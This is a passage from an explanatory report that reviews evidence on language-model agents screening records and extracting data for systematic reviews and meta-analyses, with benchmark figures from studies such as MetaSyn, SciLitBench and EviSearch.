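These are relative gains, averaged over small and large models on a single review. The exclusions probably helped because they described papers that look relevant but don't belong in the review. A review about AI in medicine contains almost all the same words as a paper about using AI to write reviews, and a model can't tell from the short question alone how to separate them. All the criteria were in one prompt, so the result supports stating them in full but doesn't show whether to split them up.

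Rewording criteria seems to matter less. Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria of seven reviews on which models had disagreed a lot. They spelled out abbreviations (CI can mean continuous integration or confidence interval), split compound criteria, turned negative statements into positive ones, and looked up vague terms in the original review. They also removed criteria that can't be checked from an abstract, such as the year of publication. Recall improved slightly, and the overall effect was modest.

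Wording the criteria can still take a lot of work. Hilkenmeier and colleagues needed 22 versions of their prompt to reach their target for agreement with human decisions. A model can hardly apply a criterion consistently until the people who wrote it agree on its meaning, and the human reviewers in this study disagreed at first. When three of them screened the same 249 records, their agreement score was only 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After they had discussed the disagreements, refined the criteria and trained further, they reached 0.82 on a new set of records.

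**Examples and reasons.** A prompt can also include example records with the correct decisions. Liu and colleagues chose examples that resembled each new record, which raised the average F1 across ten reviews from 0.458 without examples to 0.552. Randomly chosen examples reached 0.508. In SciLitBench, examples did not improve abstract screening on average. For full texts, Zabaleta and Lin added researchers' reasons to the examples, each with a quotation from the paper and a sentence of explanation, and the average F2 rose from 0.551 to 0.633.

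The researchers' reasons made the examples more useful, but SciLitBench doesn't establish that examples with reasons are better than no examples. A plain prompt averaged 0.681 in another of its full-text comparisons, and its best single result, 0.981, came from a model that saw no examples. The improvement is also less impressive because the test set contained few ineligible papers. People had kept 172 of the 200 full texts it was drawn from, so a rule that keeps everything would have an F2 of about 0.97.

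**Number of abstracts.** Putting many abstracts into one prompt saves calls. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, tried batches of 1 to 790 on records from a Cochrane review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks, with ten runs per setting. This is the sensitivity they found at selected sizes:

| Model | 1 abstract | 100 | 200 | 400 | 790 |
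|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at least 0.99 | 1.00 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97–0.99 | failed | failed |
| GPT-5 mini | not stated | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 | failed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | not stated | failed |

"Failed" means that the model did not return a usable table of decisions. The drop for GPT-5 mini in batches of 400 is more dangerous, because the model still returned a complete table but missed half of the eligible records. Larger batches helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, so screening one abstract at a time is not always safest. These models are more than a year old, and a team using a newer one would need to find its limit again. The scores may be too high, because the review was public before the test and the researchers corrected five reference decisions after all the models had disagreed with them.

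### Training a model on experts' corrections

Putting criteria and examples in a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, but Agarwal and colleagues trained a model for their review of causes of death. A larger model first screened 3,833 records without seeing the experts' decisions, and wrote out its reasoning. It got 1,346 of them wrong, and an expert explained the error in its reasoning for each one. The team then trained a smaller model on the reasoning, the corrections and the right decisions. They call this method CARF, and tested it on 1,000 new records, 166 of them eligible.

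| Model | Eligible records kept, of 166 | Ineligible records kept, of 834 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the larger model's reasoning, without expert input | 160 | 325 |
| Trained on experts' decisions only | 151 | 106 |
| Trained on reasoning, decisions and corrections (CARF) | 160 | 119 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no extra training | 156 | 149 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no extra training | 153 | 117 |

Wrong inclusions fell from 325 to 119 with the corrections, but they fell to 106 with training on the experts' decisions alone, so the drop isn't evidence that the corrections helped. The corrections may account for the nine extra eligible records, though with one training run per method, that difference could be luck. Fewer corrections might be enough, since a version with 500 of them also kept 160 eligible records, while a version with 100 kept 153.

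Some of the remaining errors are debatable. An expert re-examined 347 ineligible records that at least one model had kept, without knowing which models had kept each one, and judged that a careful reviewer could reasonably have sent 22% of them to full-text review. CARF also wrongly excluded six eligible records, and in four of them its reasoning reached the right answer and then reversed it.

### Which criteria are hard

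In tests by Huotala and colleagues, results varied more between reviews than between models. Published tests usually score only the final decision, so they do not give an error rate for each type of criterion. However, the mistakes researchers describe follow a pattern.

*Facts absent from the abstract* cause problems even when a model interprets the criterion correctly. Mäntylä and colleagues describe a paper on estimating software effort whose abstract did not mention expert judgement, the subject of the review. The model rejected it, while people kept it so that they could check the full text. Abstracts also often omit length of follow-up, blinding and the exact comparator. One remedy is to apply only the criteria that can be judged from an abstract at that stage, and leave the rest for full text. Code can check the year or language in the database record.

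Comparators are also difficult when a trial has more than two groups. Fagerberg and colleagues prompted models to include a study if any group received the treatment alone against a suitable control, even if other groups received additional treatments. Without that instruction, a model could reasonably reject such a trial because of its extra groups.

Study design is hard to judge from the word "randomised" alone, because a trial's protocol, its main results and a later analysis of the same patients may all contain it. Reviewers may want to keep all three at this stage because they will group articles by study later. Fagerberg and colleagues instructed the models to do so. A model that follows only the written criteria will tend to reject a protocol for having no results.

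Studies with the same keywords can differ in the role of their participants or subject matter. For a review of AI that tests software, the models that Mäntylä and colleagues examined included several papers about testing AI instead. In a trial that trains doctors to treat depression, the participants are the doctors, even if nearly every sentence of the abstract mentions depressed patients. The review of causes of death similarly had to separate studies that predict who will die from studies of what people died of. About three quarters of all its records failed the criterion that depends on this distinction.

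Some terms have no agreed boundary. One model did not count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry, whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software. Both readings are plausible, so the protocol needs to define the term, preferably with an example just inside the boundary and one just outside.

### When the agent writes the criteria

An agent can also draft the criteria itself from the review question alone. If asked whether staying on an antidepressant prevents relapse, it might accept trials of any length, or trials that moved patients to a different drug. Either choice could produce a sound review, but its eligibility rules would differ from those of the review by Kato and colleagues, and its average could differ too. Unlike a mistake on a single abstract, such a choice affects every record in the same direction. Measuring sensitivity against the agent's own criteria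 would not reveal the problem, because an agent can apply the wrong criteria without error.

No study seems to have directly tested agents that write a review's criteria from scratch. The nearest evidence comes from ReviewPilot, which writes its own guidance on borderline cases. ReviewPilot lost more eligible records than the systems it was compared with. Its guidance may have contributed by narrowing the criteria, but the comparison did not test the guidance separately from the rest of the system.

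An agent that drafts criteria after reading the search results can fit them to the studies it has found or to the findings in their abstracts. Registering a protocol is meant to prevent this. Reviewers do legitimately refine criteria during screening, and *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* recommends using the model's explanations of its decisions to do so, since they can expose an ambiguous term. It is safer to make such changes on a small sample, have a person approve them, and then screen every record again under the final criteria, including those the agent has already rejected.

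## How many eligible studies does an agent miss?

Language models miss far fewer eligible studies when they screen records one at a time than when they write a whole review. When told to keep any doubtful record, the better models often miss fewer than one eligible study in ten. In MetaSyn, the largest test of whole reviews, finished reports left out about half or more of the eligible studies, and researchers have only partly explained why.

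### Screening one record at a time

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on five reviews from a department at Mahidol University in Bangkok. The reviews cover hernia surgery, antiviral drugs after kidney transplants, osteoporosis, statins, and the cost-effectiveness of heart-failure drugs. Together they had 10,819 test records, 181 of them eligible.

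Each model checked the abstract for the population, then the intervention and comparison, the outcome and the study design. For each, it recorded what the abstract contained and whether that matched the criterion. It was instructed to reject a record only if the abstract clearly contradicted a criterion. The team tuned the prompts on five other records per review, aiming to miss no eligible studies, however much extra reading this caused.

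| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies missed on abstracts, of 181 | 2 | 5 | 33 |
| Sensitivity in the worst and best review | 90%, 100% | 90%, 100% | 77%, 89% |
| Records kept, of 10,819 | 824 | 1,026 | 377 |
| Eligible studies missed on full texts, of 181 | 8 to 12 | 7 | 31 |

Gemini kept fewer than 8% of the records and missed two eligible studies. Qwen kept less than half as many records but missed 33, which is too many for most reviews.

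The last row comes from a separate test on full texts. Each model received the papers it had kept plus the eligible ones it had wrongly rejected, so mistakes on abstracts did not affect the result. The prompt for this test required the model to reject a paper if anything was missing or unclear, and both Gemini and Llama missed more studies than before. Gemini's result varied between runs. A review that used Llama for both stages would miss between 9 and 12 of the 181 studies, because the studies it missed at each stage were partly different.

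Many of the misses were mistakes of interpretation. Gemini did not infer that patients taking osteoporosis drugs have osteoporosis, and it rejected studies of people over 40 or over 70 when the criterion called for adults. Qwen sometimes required every item on a list when any one of them was enough.

A perfect score on a small review is only limited evidence that a model rarely misses eligible studies. The hernia review had 18 eligible studies in the test, and a model that misses one study in ten on average would still find all 18 about 15% of the time.

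Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) had already run a broader test with models from 2023 and 2024, described in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. They repeated the published searches for all 23 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. This gave them 119,695 records with abstracts, including 271 that the Cochrane authors had selected for their reviews.

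| Model | Eligible records found, of 271 | Ineligible records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 271 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 245 | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B | 228 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 223 | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 205 | 98% |

GPT-3.5 found every eligible study, but its prompt pushed it to keep more than half of all records. Keeping every record that either GPT-4o or Claude kept would have cut the misses to 17, while still rejecting about 95% of the ineligible records.

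Sanghera and colleagues chose each model's prompt using 800 records that already contained all 271 eligible ones. The full collection added only ineligible records, so the size of this test adds little evidence about sensitivity. The sensitivity figures come from the same eligible studies used to choose the prompts and may be too high.

Scores also depend on which human decisions count as correct. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025), three small models rated 30,566 records from three reviews on a scale from 0 to 100. People had kept 458 of these records after reading the abstracts, but only 80 after reading the full texts. With a cut-off of 50 and a majority vote, the models found more than 90% of the abstract-stage records in each review, including all 80 eligible studies. The abstract-stage records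 they missed were all ones that people rejected after reading the full texts. Tests that use abstract decisions as the reference standard, such as the ReviewPilot comparison, may therefore make a system's misses look more harmful than they are.

The best cut-off varied widely between reviews. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 65 in one review, 55 in another and 97 in the third, which was about antibiotic-resistant bacteria. In that review the model kept about 87% of the ineligible records whether the cut-off was 25, 50 or 75. A team would have to screen a sample by hand to discover this.

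*Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (November 2026) tested 11 newer models on three topics in materials science. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.90 on all three topics. The searches returned 14,595 records on machine learning for concrete, 11,659 on the movement of water and ions through nanopores, and 2,533 on a way of extracting lithium. Experts labelled between 200 and 440 records per topic.

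For GPT-5.6 Sol, the published F1 and F2 scores imply a sensitivity of about 94% for concrete, 98% for nanopores and 88% for lithium. The lithium figure is uncertain because the labelled sample probably contained few relevant papers. When the team ran the model on the whole lithium collection, it classified only 15 records as relevant, so the sample is unlikely to have contained more than about 20, and one or two misses could explain the whole shortfall. Relevant papers are this rare in many real searches, where a few hundred labelled records are too few to measure sensitivity well.

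Sensitivity was lower in a review whose criteria need more interpretation. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, screened records for a review of the meaning people read into each other's gaze. Many papers track eye movements without studying their social meaning, and others study it without using the expected terms. GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records in files of about 100 and found 82.6% of the 316 studies that full-text reading confirmed as eligible. The researchers instructed it to mark doubtful records as unclear and counted these as kept. It kept over 40% of all records and still missed 55 eligible studies. Human screeners found a similar share of the eligible studies, 82% to 83%.

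### MetaSyn: from search to finished report

All of these tests start from a list of records and end with a decision on each. MetaSyn, which Xie and colleagues released in June 2026, also covers the search and the finished report. Its 422 meta-analyses come from the Nature Portfolio, a group of scientific journals, and each has a question, criteria and a list of included studies. The team reserved 86 for testing.

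For every test review, a system searches the same collection of 140,585 article records from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The team built the collection mostly by searching PubMed for the titles of included studies and saving the other results too, so it contains many articles that look relevant but don't qualify. The team bases scores on the included articles it could match to PubMed by title, here called reference articles. Test reviews have 19.5 reference articles on average, although the original reviews report 29.3 included studies or articles. For the antidepressant review, which covers 40 trials, the team matched 33 articles.

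A retriever first ranks the collection by how well each article fits the question. The best retriever, which the team trained on the other reviews, placed 84.2% of the reference articles in its top 100 and 91.7% in its top 200. A standard keyword ranking placed 64.6% in its top 100.

The team then tried four ways of getting from retrieved articles to a report:

- One-pass generation gave a model the top 200 titles and abstracts with the review's criteria.
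- ProtoMA, the team's own staged system, wrote criteria and search queries, screened the results, extracted information and then wrote the report.
- GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research are deep-research agents that searched the same collection.

These are the results with the best retriever:

| System | Model | Articles listed per report | Share of reference articles listed | Precision of the list |
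|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.6 | 51.2% | 71.1% |
| One pass | GLM-5.1 | 12.0 | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| One pass | GPT-5.4 | 10.2 | 48.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoMA | GPT-5.4 | 9.3 | 39.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 30.3% | 76.7% |
| Open Deep Research | GPT-5.4 | 4.5 | 27.2% | 75.6% |

Even the best of these would list only about 17 of the 33 articles in a review like the one on antidepressants. Systems often included articles that others left out. Pooling the final lists from all 12 combinations of system, model and retriever that the team ran would have covered 75.7% of the reference articles.

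**Screening accuracy.** Screening accuracy can be high even when an agent misses half of the eligible studies. In the same study, one-pass generation with GPT-5.4 had a screening accuracy of 95.1% on the articles it saw. About 17 of the 200 articles in a typical prompt were reference articles. GPT-5.4 listed 8 or 9 of them and wrongly added one or two others, which makes about 10 mistakes in 200 decisions. Listing no articles would result in about 17 mistakes, or an accuracy of about 92%. The measure also excludes any reference article that the retriever failed to find.

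Xie and colleagues also removed the need to search. They first put every reference article at the top of the 200, and GPT-5.4 listed 48.6% of the reference articles. They then gave it only the reference articles, so it had nothing ineligible to reject. It listed 48.0%, though copying out the whole input would have scored 100%. It listed no articles for eight of the 86 reviews, but the average for the other 78 was still about 53%, so the empty lists explain only a small part of the shortfall.

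**Short lists.** The deep-research agents found less to begin with. GPT-Researcher saw about 47 distinct articles per review and Open Deep Research about 36, because many of their searches returned the same articles again. In a smaller trial on 12 reviews, GPT-Researcher's 13 searches returned 260 results, of which only 48 were different. The articles it saw in the main test contained 72.3% of the reference articles. It then listed 5.5 articles on average, and even if all of them were correct, 5.5 is only 28% of 19.5. (The 30.3% in the table can be slightly higher because it averages over reviews, and small reviews are easier to cover.)

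The prompts set no limit on the length of the list. An agent writing a readable report may cite only the few studies it discusses, as an ordinary article would, but the experiment did not test this explanation. GPT-Researcher listed more of the reference articles when the team put them first in every search. It then listed 48.8% of them, about the same share as one-pass generation.

ProtoMA had an explicit screening step that required a verdict on every article it retrieved, so it could not leave one out by oversight. It retrieved 79.3% of the reference articles but accepted only 49.0% of the ones it retrieved. Every article it accepted appeared in the final report, so all the losses after the search came from screening.

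### Why the results differ so much

The choice of model does not explain the gap. GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of the eligible studies in the gaze review but listed 48.4% of the reference articles in MetaSyn. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much older model, missed almost no eligible studies in the Bangkok reviews.

The amount of text in the prompt probably matters in some settings. When Figalová and colleagues gave models all 1,131 records in one file instead of files of about 100, sensitivity fell from 82.6% to 66.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.2% to 66.1% for Gemini 3. But in Fagerberg and colleagues' batch-size test, the strongest models handled 200 abstracts at once with little or no loss. In MetaSyn, cutting GPT-5.4's input from 200 abstracts to only the reference articles, about 20, did not raise the share of those articles it listed. This also rules out the similar but ineligible articles as the main cause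 of its omissions.

**Prompts that favour precision.** Screening prompts often tell the model to keep doubtful records for full-text reading. A MetaSyn report has to name the final set of studies, and Xie and colleagues describe no rule for keeping unclear cases. The resulting precision is much higher in MetaSyn, where about three quarters of the articles in most lists were reference articles. In the Bangkok reviews, about a fifth of the records Gemini kept were eligible, and in the Cochrane test, fewer than 4% of those GPT-4o kept were. A model that includes a study only when its abstract clearly meets the criteria will have high precision but miss many eligible studies.

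This is the most plausible explanation for much of the gap. It also fits the eight empty lists, since a model that is given 20 eligible abstracts and selects none has more likely applied the criteria too strictly than overlooked them all. Repeating the MetaSyn runs with an instruction to keep anything unclear would test this directly, but the published results don't include such a run.

**Abstracts without full texts.** The original reviewers made their final decisions from full papers. In MetaSyn, Open Deep Research could read up to 3,000 characters of an article's text, and the other systems worked mainly from abstracts. The abstracts of some reference articles may not show whether the articles qualify. An analysis of software-engineering reviews gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Of the 49 disagreements in which a model rejected a paper that people kept, Mäntylä and colleagues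 attributed 10 to information missing from the abstract, 14 to the model misjudging the topic, and 12 to the model reading a key term more narrowly than the researchers did.

ProtoMA screened on even less text, because it cut abstracts to 500 characters, or about 75 words. The median title and abstract in the Bangkok reviews had between 244 and 312 words. The first 75 words of an abstract often cover the background and aim but not the comparison group or follow-up. The cut must have hurt ProtoMA's screening somewhat, but one-pass generation used uncut abstracts and kept a similar share (51.0%) of the reference articles in its input. Either the cut mattered less than one would expect or the separate screening step made up for some of the damage. Running ProtoMA with full abstracts would show which.

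Self-written criteria seem to be a minor factor. ProtoMA wrote its own from the PICO fields, while the other systems received the reviewers' criteria. In a separate experiment, the team took those criteria away from two of the other systems but left them the PICO fields. One-pass generation with GPT-5.4 fell by one point to 47.4%. GPT-Researcher rose from 30.3% to 35.8% while its precision fell by about five points, perhaps because its own criteria were looser.

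**Incomplete reference lists.** The team matched an average of only 67.7% of the included titles in each test review to PubMed. The rest may include conference papers and trial-registry entries that PubMed lacks. An incomplete list can make a correct inclusion look wrong, which lowers precision, but it cannot explain why a system left out an article on the list. The unmatched studies are probably harder to find than the matched ones, in which case the systems would cover an even smaller share of the full evidence.

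The MetaSyn paper does not report two comparisons that would narrow down the cause. In one, a model would judge each article separately, given the full abstract, the reviewers' criteria and an instruction to keep unclear cases. In the other, human readers would judge the reference articles from the same abstracts. If careful readers also accepted only half, the main problem would be the lack of full texts. The newest models in the published runs are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol may do better. For now, a model's high score on abstract screening is not good evidence that it will include most of the eligible studies in a finished review.

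### When the reference standard is wrong

All of these scores are measured against human decisions, but people miss studies too. Sanghera and colleagues had three researchers screen the 800 records from their smaller set, and each found between 72% and 78% of the studies that the Cochrane authors had included. The Cochrane authors score 100% because their decisions are the reference standard. They may also have had a clearer idea of what they were looking for than the published criteria convey.

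Errors in the reference standard can make a system look worse or better than it is. In the earlier example of 2,000 records, the system found 38 of 40 eligible studies, a sensitivity of 95%. Suppose the human reviewers had overlooked four more eligible studies.

| | Finds 3 of the 4 overlooked studies | Finds none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity | 38 ÷ 40 = 95% | 38 ÷ 40 = 95% |
| True sensitivity | 41 ÷ 44 = 93% | 38 ÷ 44 = 86% |
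| Correct inclusions counted as errors | 3 | 0 |

If people and models have trouble with the same vague abstracts, the case in the last column is more likely, and the measured sensitivity is too high. A test based only on the human decisions cannot show which case applies.

Some apparent false inclusions are correct, but the share seems to vary widely. Mäntylä and colleagues examined 108 disagreements between models and researchers and attributed five to human error. In four of the five, people had kept a paper that the model rejected, so only one of the 59 apparent false inclusions was attributed to human error. In the causes-of-death review by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, the expert considered 22% of the apparent false inclusions reasonable at the abstract stage, though some of those would have failed at full text.

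The largest apparent gain over human searching comes from materials science. A team had earlier collected data on the density of silicate glasses by hand from 48 Elsevier papers. In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, researchers repeated the task with a language model, limited to the same publisher and period, and it identified 205 papers with such data. Much of the difference may come from the broader search and not from better judgement, because the hand search had focused on selected journals. The result shows that the hand search was incomplete, but the completeness of the new search is unknown because the paper gives no error rate for the 205 papers and does not state how many of the original 48 are among them.

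Figalová and colleagues used a design that can reveal eligible studies that human reviewers miss. One experienced reviewer, a team of four trained students and two model runs screened the same records, and every record that at least one of them kept went on to full-text reading. The experienced reviewer missed about 55 of the 316 eligible studies. The usual design might have treated that reviewer's decisions as the reference standard, which would have made their sensitivity 100% by definition. Two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same settings disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them eligible. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised sensitivity from about 83% to 87%.

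This reference standard has gaps too. Nobody read the full texts of the 209 records that all four screenings had rejected, and the team could not obtain another 63 papers. The person who had done the solo screening also judged all the full texts alone.

Checking a random sample of the rejected records works poorly when eligible studies are rare. In the antidepressant review, people rejected 13,274 records based on their abstracts. If someone read 300 of those papers in full, chosen at random, and found none eligible, as many as 1% of the rejected records could still be eligible. That would be about 130 missed trials, more than three times the number in the review. Reading the records on which independent screeners disagree finds more missed studies per hour, but it cannot find a study that all of them rejected.

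## How does an agent turn each paper into a study summary?

The model that writes the synthesis usually works only from a short summary of each included paper. If a summary gives a wrong result, such as the wrong number of relapses, the synthesis will repeat the error unless someone checks the paper. A summary can be a row of fixed fields, a paragraph of text, or both.

### The extraction schema

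For a meta-analysis, the schema needs fields for the numbers that code uses to calculate an effect. *AutoForest* (2026), which describes a program that draws the charts of a meta-analysis, lists them. For a yes-or-no outcome such as relapse, they are the number of events and the number of patients in each arm. For a measured outcome such as blood pressure, they are the mean, standard deviation and number of patients in each arm.

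A field name alone can be ambiguous, since "sample size" could mean the number of patients a trial enrolled or the number it analysed. *EviStreams* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for dental guidelines in which each field on the form has a description, hints about where to look, rules for the output, and examples. One rule is to return the number analysed. Reviewers try the form on three to five papers and correct the fields the model gets wrong.

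Ordinary code can then check ranges as well as types, for instance that the number of relapses doesn't exceed the number of patients in the arm. These checks won't catch a plausible number taken from the wrong column.

To catch that kind of mistake, a person needs to see where the number came from. Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *EviSearch*, built a system for cancer trials that stores each value's page, a supporting quotation, and whether the value came from text, a table or a figure. Joshi, Shethia and colleagues (2026), in *SLIDERS*, also store the model's reason for linking the passage to the value. They found that a model may invent a value when a passage contains nothing relevant, because the schema requires an answer. Their program therefore checks for relevant evidence first, and skips extraction if there is none.

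### One abstract as a row and as a paragraph

Suppose a review of antidepressants includes a trial with this imaginary abstract: "We randomly assigned 240 adults whose major depression had remitted on sertraline to continue the drug or switch to placebo, double-blind. By week 26, 15 of 118 patients on sertraline and 35 of 116 on placebo had relapsed. By week 52, the numbers were 24 and 46. The difference was smaller in patients with a first episode. Nausea was more common with sertraline."

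A schema that asks for relapses at the end of the trial might produce this row:

| Field | Value | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised, double-blind | "randomly assigned", "double-blind" |
| Patients randomised | 240 | "240 adults" |
| Time point | 52 weeks | "By week 52" |
| Sertraline, relapsed / analysed | 24 / 118 | "the numbers were 24"; "of 118" |
| Placebo, relapsed / analysed | 46 / 116 | "and 46"; "of 116" |
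| Definition of relapse | Not in abstract | None |

A free-text summary might read: "Adults who stayed on sertraline relapsed about half as often over a year as those who switched to placebo. The benefit was smaller after a first episode, and nausea was more common with sertraline."

The row omits the nausea and the weaker effect after a first episode because it has no fields for them. The paragraph includes both, but omits the counts and the six patients who were randomised but missing from the analysis. Without the counts, "about half as often" could describe a trial of 30 patients or 3,000, so the agent writing the synthesis can't tell how much weight to give the result. An agent can pass on both the row and the paragraph, as long as any numbers in the paragraph come from the row.

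### Accuracy by kind of item

Models do best on facts a paper states outright. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tested a system at the UK Health Security Agency on 24 studies of measures against COVID-19, such as testing and isolation. For each field, a search step picked out passages and Llama 3 70B summarised them. Reviewers rated 68% of 173 answers acceptable, meaning about as good as they would expect from a human reviewer.

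| Field | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Objective | 92% |
| Setting | 92% |
| Study design | 90% |
| Participants | 67% |
| Time period | 54% |
| Outcome | 50% |
| Intervention | 46% |

The questions probably caused some of the failures. For the time period, the team asked how long the study lasted, while the human reviewers had recorded its dates. Answers also varied between runs. When the team repeated each extraction ten times, the most common answer came up 7.1 times on average, though a change of wording counted as a different answer.

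*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 36 sepsis studies. Between 82% and 92% of background items were scored as correct. For numerical outcomes such as deaths, the scores were 81% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 64% for ChatGPT-4o and 28% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gap is partly due to scoring, because a background item passed if about 80% of its information was right, whereas outcome numbers had to be correct. Asking the model to review its own answer raised Gemini's outcome score to 63%, but in the first of three sessions the other two models made more outcome errors with this prompt than without it.

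Naming the outcomes that the review needs is more useful than self-review. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested this on 58 trials in six meta-analyses, listing, for example, the bone-density sites to look for. Recall rose by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for self-review, and precision barely changed. Missing values made up 88% of errors across the paper's experiments, which used models from 2024 and 2025.

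Omissions seem to make up a smaller share of newer models' errors. Kosuri and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from completed reviews, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90. They then examined 1,003 differences from the reviewers' data, mostly in fields with low scores. Only 298 were clear model errors. Of these, 138 were omissions and 160 were values from the wrong arm, time point, patient group or similar, which are harder to notice than omissions.

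Most of the remaining differences came from mistakes in the reference data, unwritten conventions, or fields that could reasonably be read in two ways. Detailed field definitions raised F1 by 0.05 on average, but on one form about diagnostic tests they raised Claude's score from 0.25 to 0.72. The team had refined the definitions on papers from the same reviews, so a new review might gain less. Splitting extraction into several calls made little difference. In *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a single direct prompt mostly beat multi-stage methods on 90 farming papers.

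**Tables and figures.** The main difficulty with tables is now deciding which rows to include and how to name them, not copying the numbers. In a ten-paper test, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that current models agreed on the values but differed on these choices. Figures are harder. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) reports accuracy above 90% for most of 30 materials-science papers, and links the low scores mainly to values read from graphs. *PlotPick* (2026) presents software for reading charts, but has not yet tested it on real trial figures or measured how often it assigns a value to the wrong arm.

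A trial may report a mean with its 95% confidence interval but omit the standard deviation, which then has to be calculated. In a large sample, it is roughly √n × (upper limit − lower limit) ÷ 3.92. For 100 patients and an interval from 8 to 12, that gives 10.2. Human reviewers often make such conversions without recording them, and about 24% of the differences that Kosuri and colleagues examined came from conventions of this kind. It is safer to have the model extract the printed numbers and code do the arithmetic. Tan and D'Souza tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL without access to code in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026). When asked how many papers in a set had a sample size above 100, the models were right only 20% of the time.

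**Judgements.** In early 2024, GPT-4 extracted explicit facts well but was much less accurate on judgements. *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction* (Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten COVID-19 modelling papers. GPT-4 got 28 of 30 explicit facts right, but only 15 of 30 items that required judging how a paper modelled human behaviour. Even these scores came after seven rounds of changing the prompts on the same papers. The two researchers initially disagreed on 11 of the 30 judgements, so these were hard for people too. More recently, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* found that a model's ratings of individual kinds of bias in 29 trials were 73% accurate in one run and 76% in another.

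### Using disagreement to find doubtful values

If two models extract the same fields separately, a person can limit their checking to the fields where the models differ. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. Both models were fully correct in 315 fields, or 82%. The abstract reports that at least one was correct in 95.1% of fields, but its breakdown adds up to 339 fields, or 88%.

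The models gave the same answer in 342 fields. Since both were fully correct in only 315, at least 27 of the shared answers were incomplete or wrong. A person who checked only the disagreements would miss all of these. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026) cites a similar result for two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, with 94% accuracy for values on which they agreed.

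EviSearch fills in 133 columns for each trial of a type of advanced prostate cancer. It creates disagreement by giving two agents different access to the paper. One receives the whole paper, including page images, while the other searches the text page by page and can't see the figures. A third agent extracts the values itself before seeing the other two sets of answers and choosing between them. Finally, a verifier reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with the chosen value.

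A person checks a field if the first two agents disagree on it or the verifier can't reproduce its value. These fields make up 15.6% of the total and contain 40% of the errors. For one trial, the person would check about 21 fields and find errors in about 6, leaving 8 or 9 errors in the unchecked fields. Correcting every error in the checked fields would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%. Checking the same number of fields at random would raise it only to 93.0%.

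The searching agent alone scored 92.3%, so the extra agents did not make the unchecked table more accurate. All the agents run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, and may well misread papers in the same way. The verifier's failure to reproduce a value is also weak evidence that the value is wrong. When Ahuja and colleagues tried removing every such value, 53% of the removed values were correct.

### Reconciling extracts with code

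A single model can also extract conflicting values when it reads a long document in pieces. For example, one passage may give a group size of 147 and another 189. SLIDERS stores every extract as a row in a database and uses an agent to resolve the conflicts.

The agent first chooses the variables that identify a finding, which in a clinical review could be the population, intervention, outcome and time point. It standardises their names so that related rows fall into the same group. It then compares the values, source passages and reasons within each group, and distinguishes four cases:

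- Duplicate rows describe the same finding, and the agent merges them but keeps all the sources.
- Complementary rows each hold part of the answer, so it combines them.
- Conflicting rows give different values for the same thing. The agent keeps the better-supported one, and prefers a direct quotation to a calculated value.
- Some rows only appear to conflict, because they use different definitions or levels of detail. These all stay.

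The agent writes the changes in SQL, a language for querying and editing databases. Another agent compares the result with the stated intention, and the program undoes the changes if the two don't match.

When the tables were too big for a model to read at once, removing reconciliation cut accuracy from 79% to 61% on questions about 100 Wikipedia pages and from 55% to 36% on questions about 100 companies' financial reports. When the right value was among the extracts, the agent chose it about 80% of the time. There is less evidence on clinical questions. On questions drawn from 100 systematic reviews, with much shorter documents, SLIDERS scored 71.5 and a single call to GPT-5 scored 66.2.

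### Errors that distort a review

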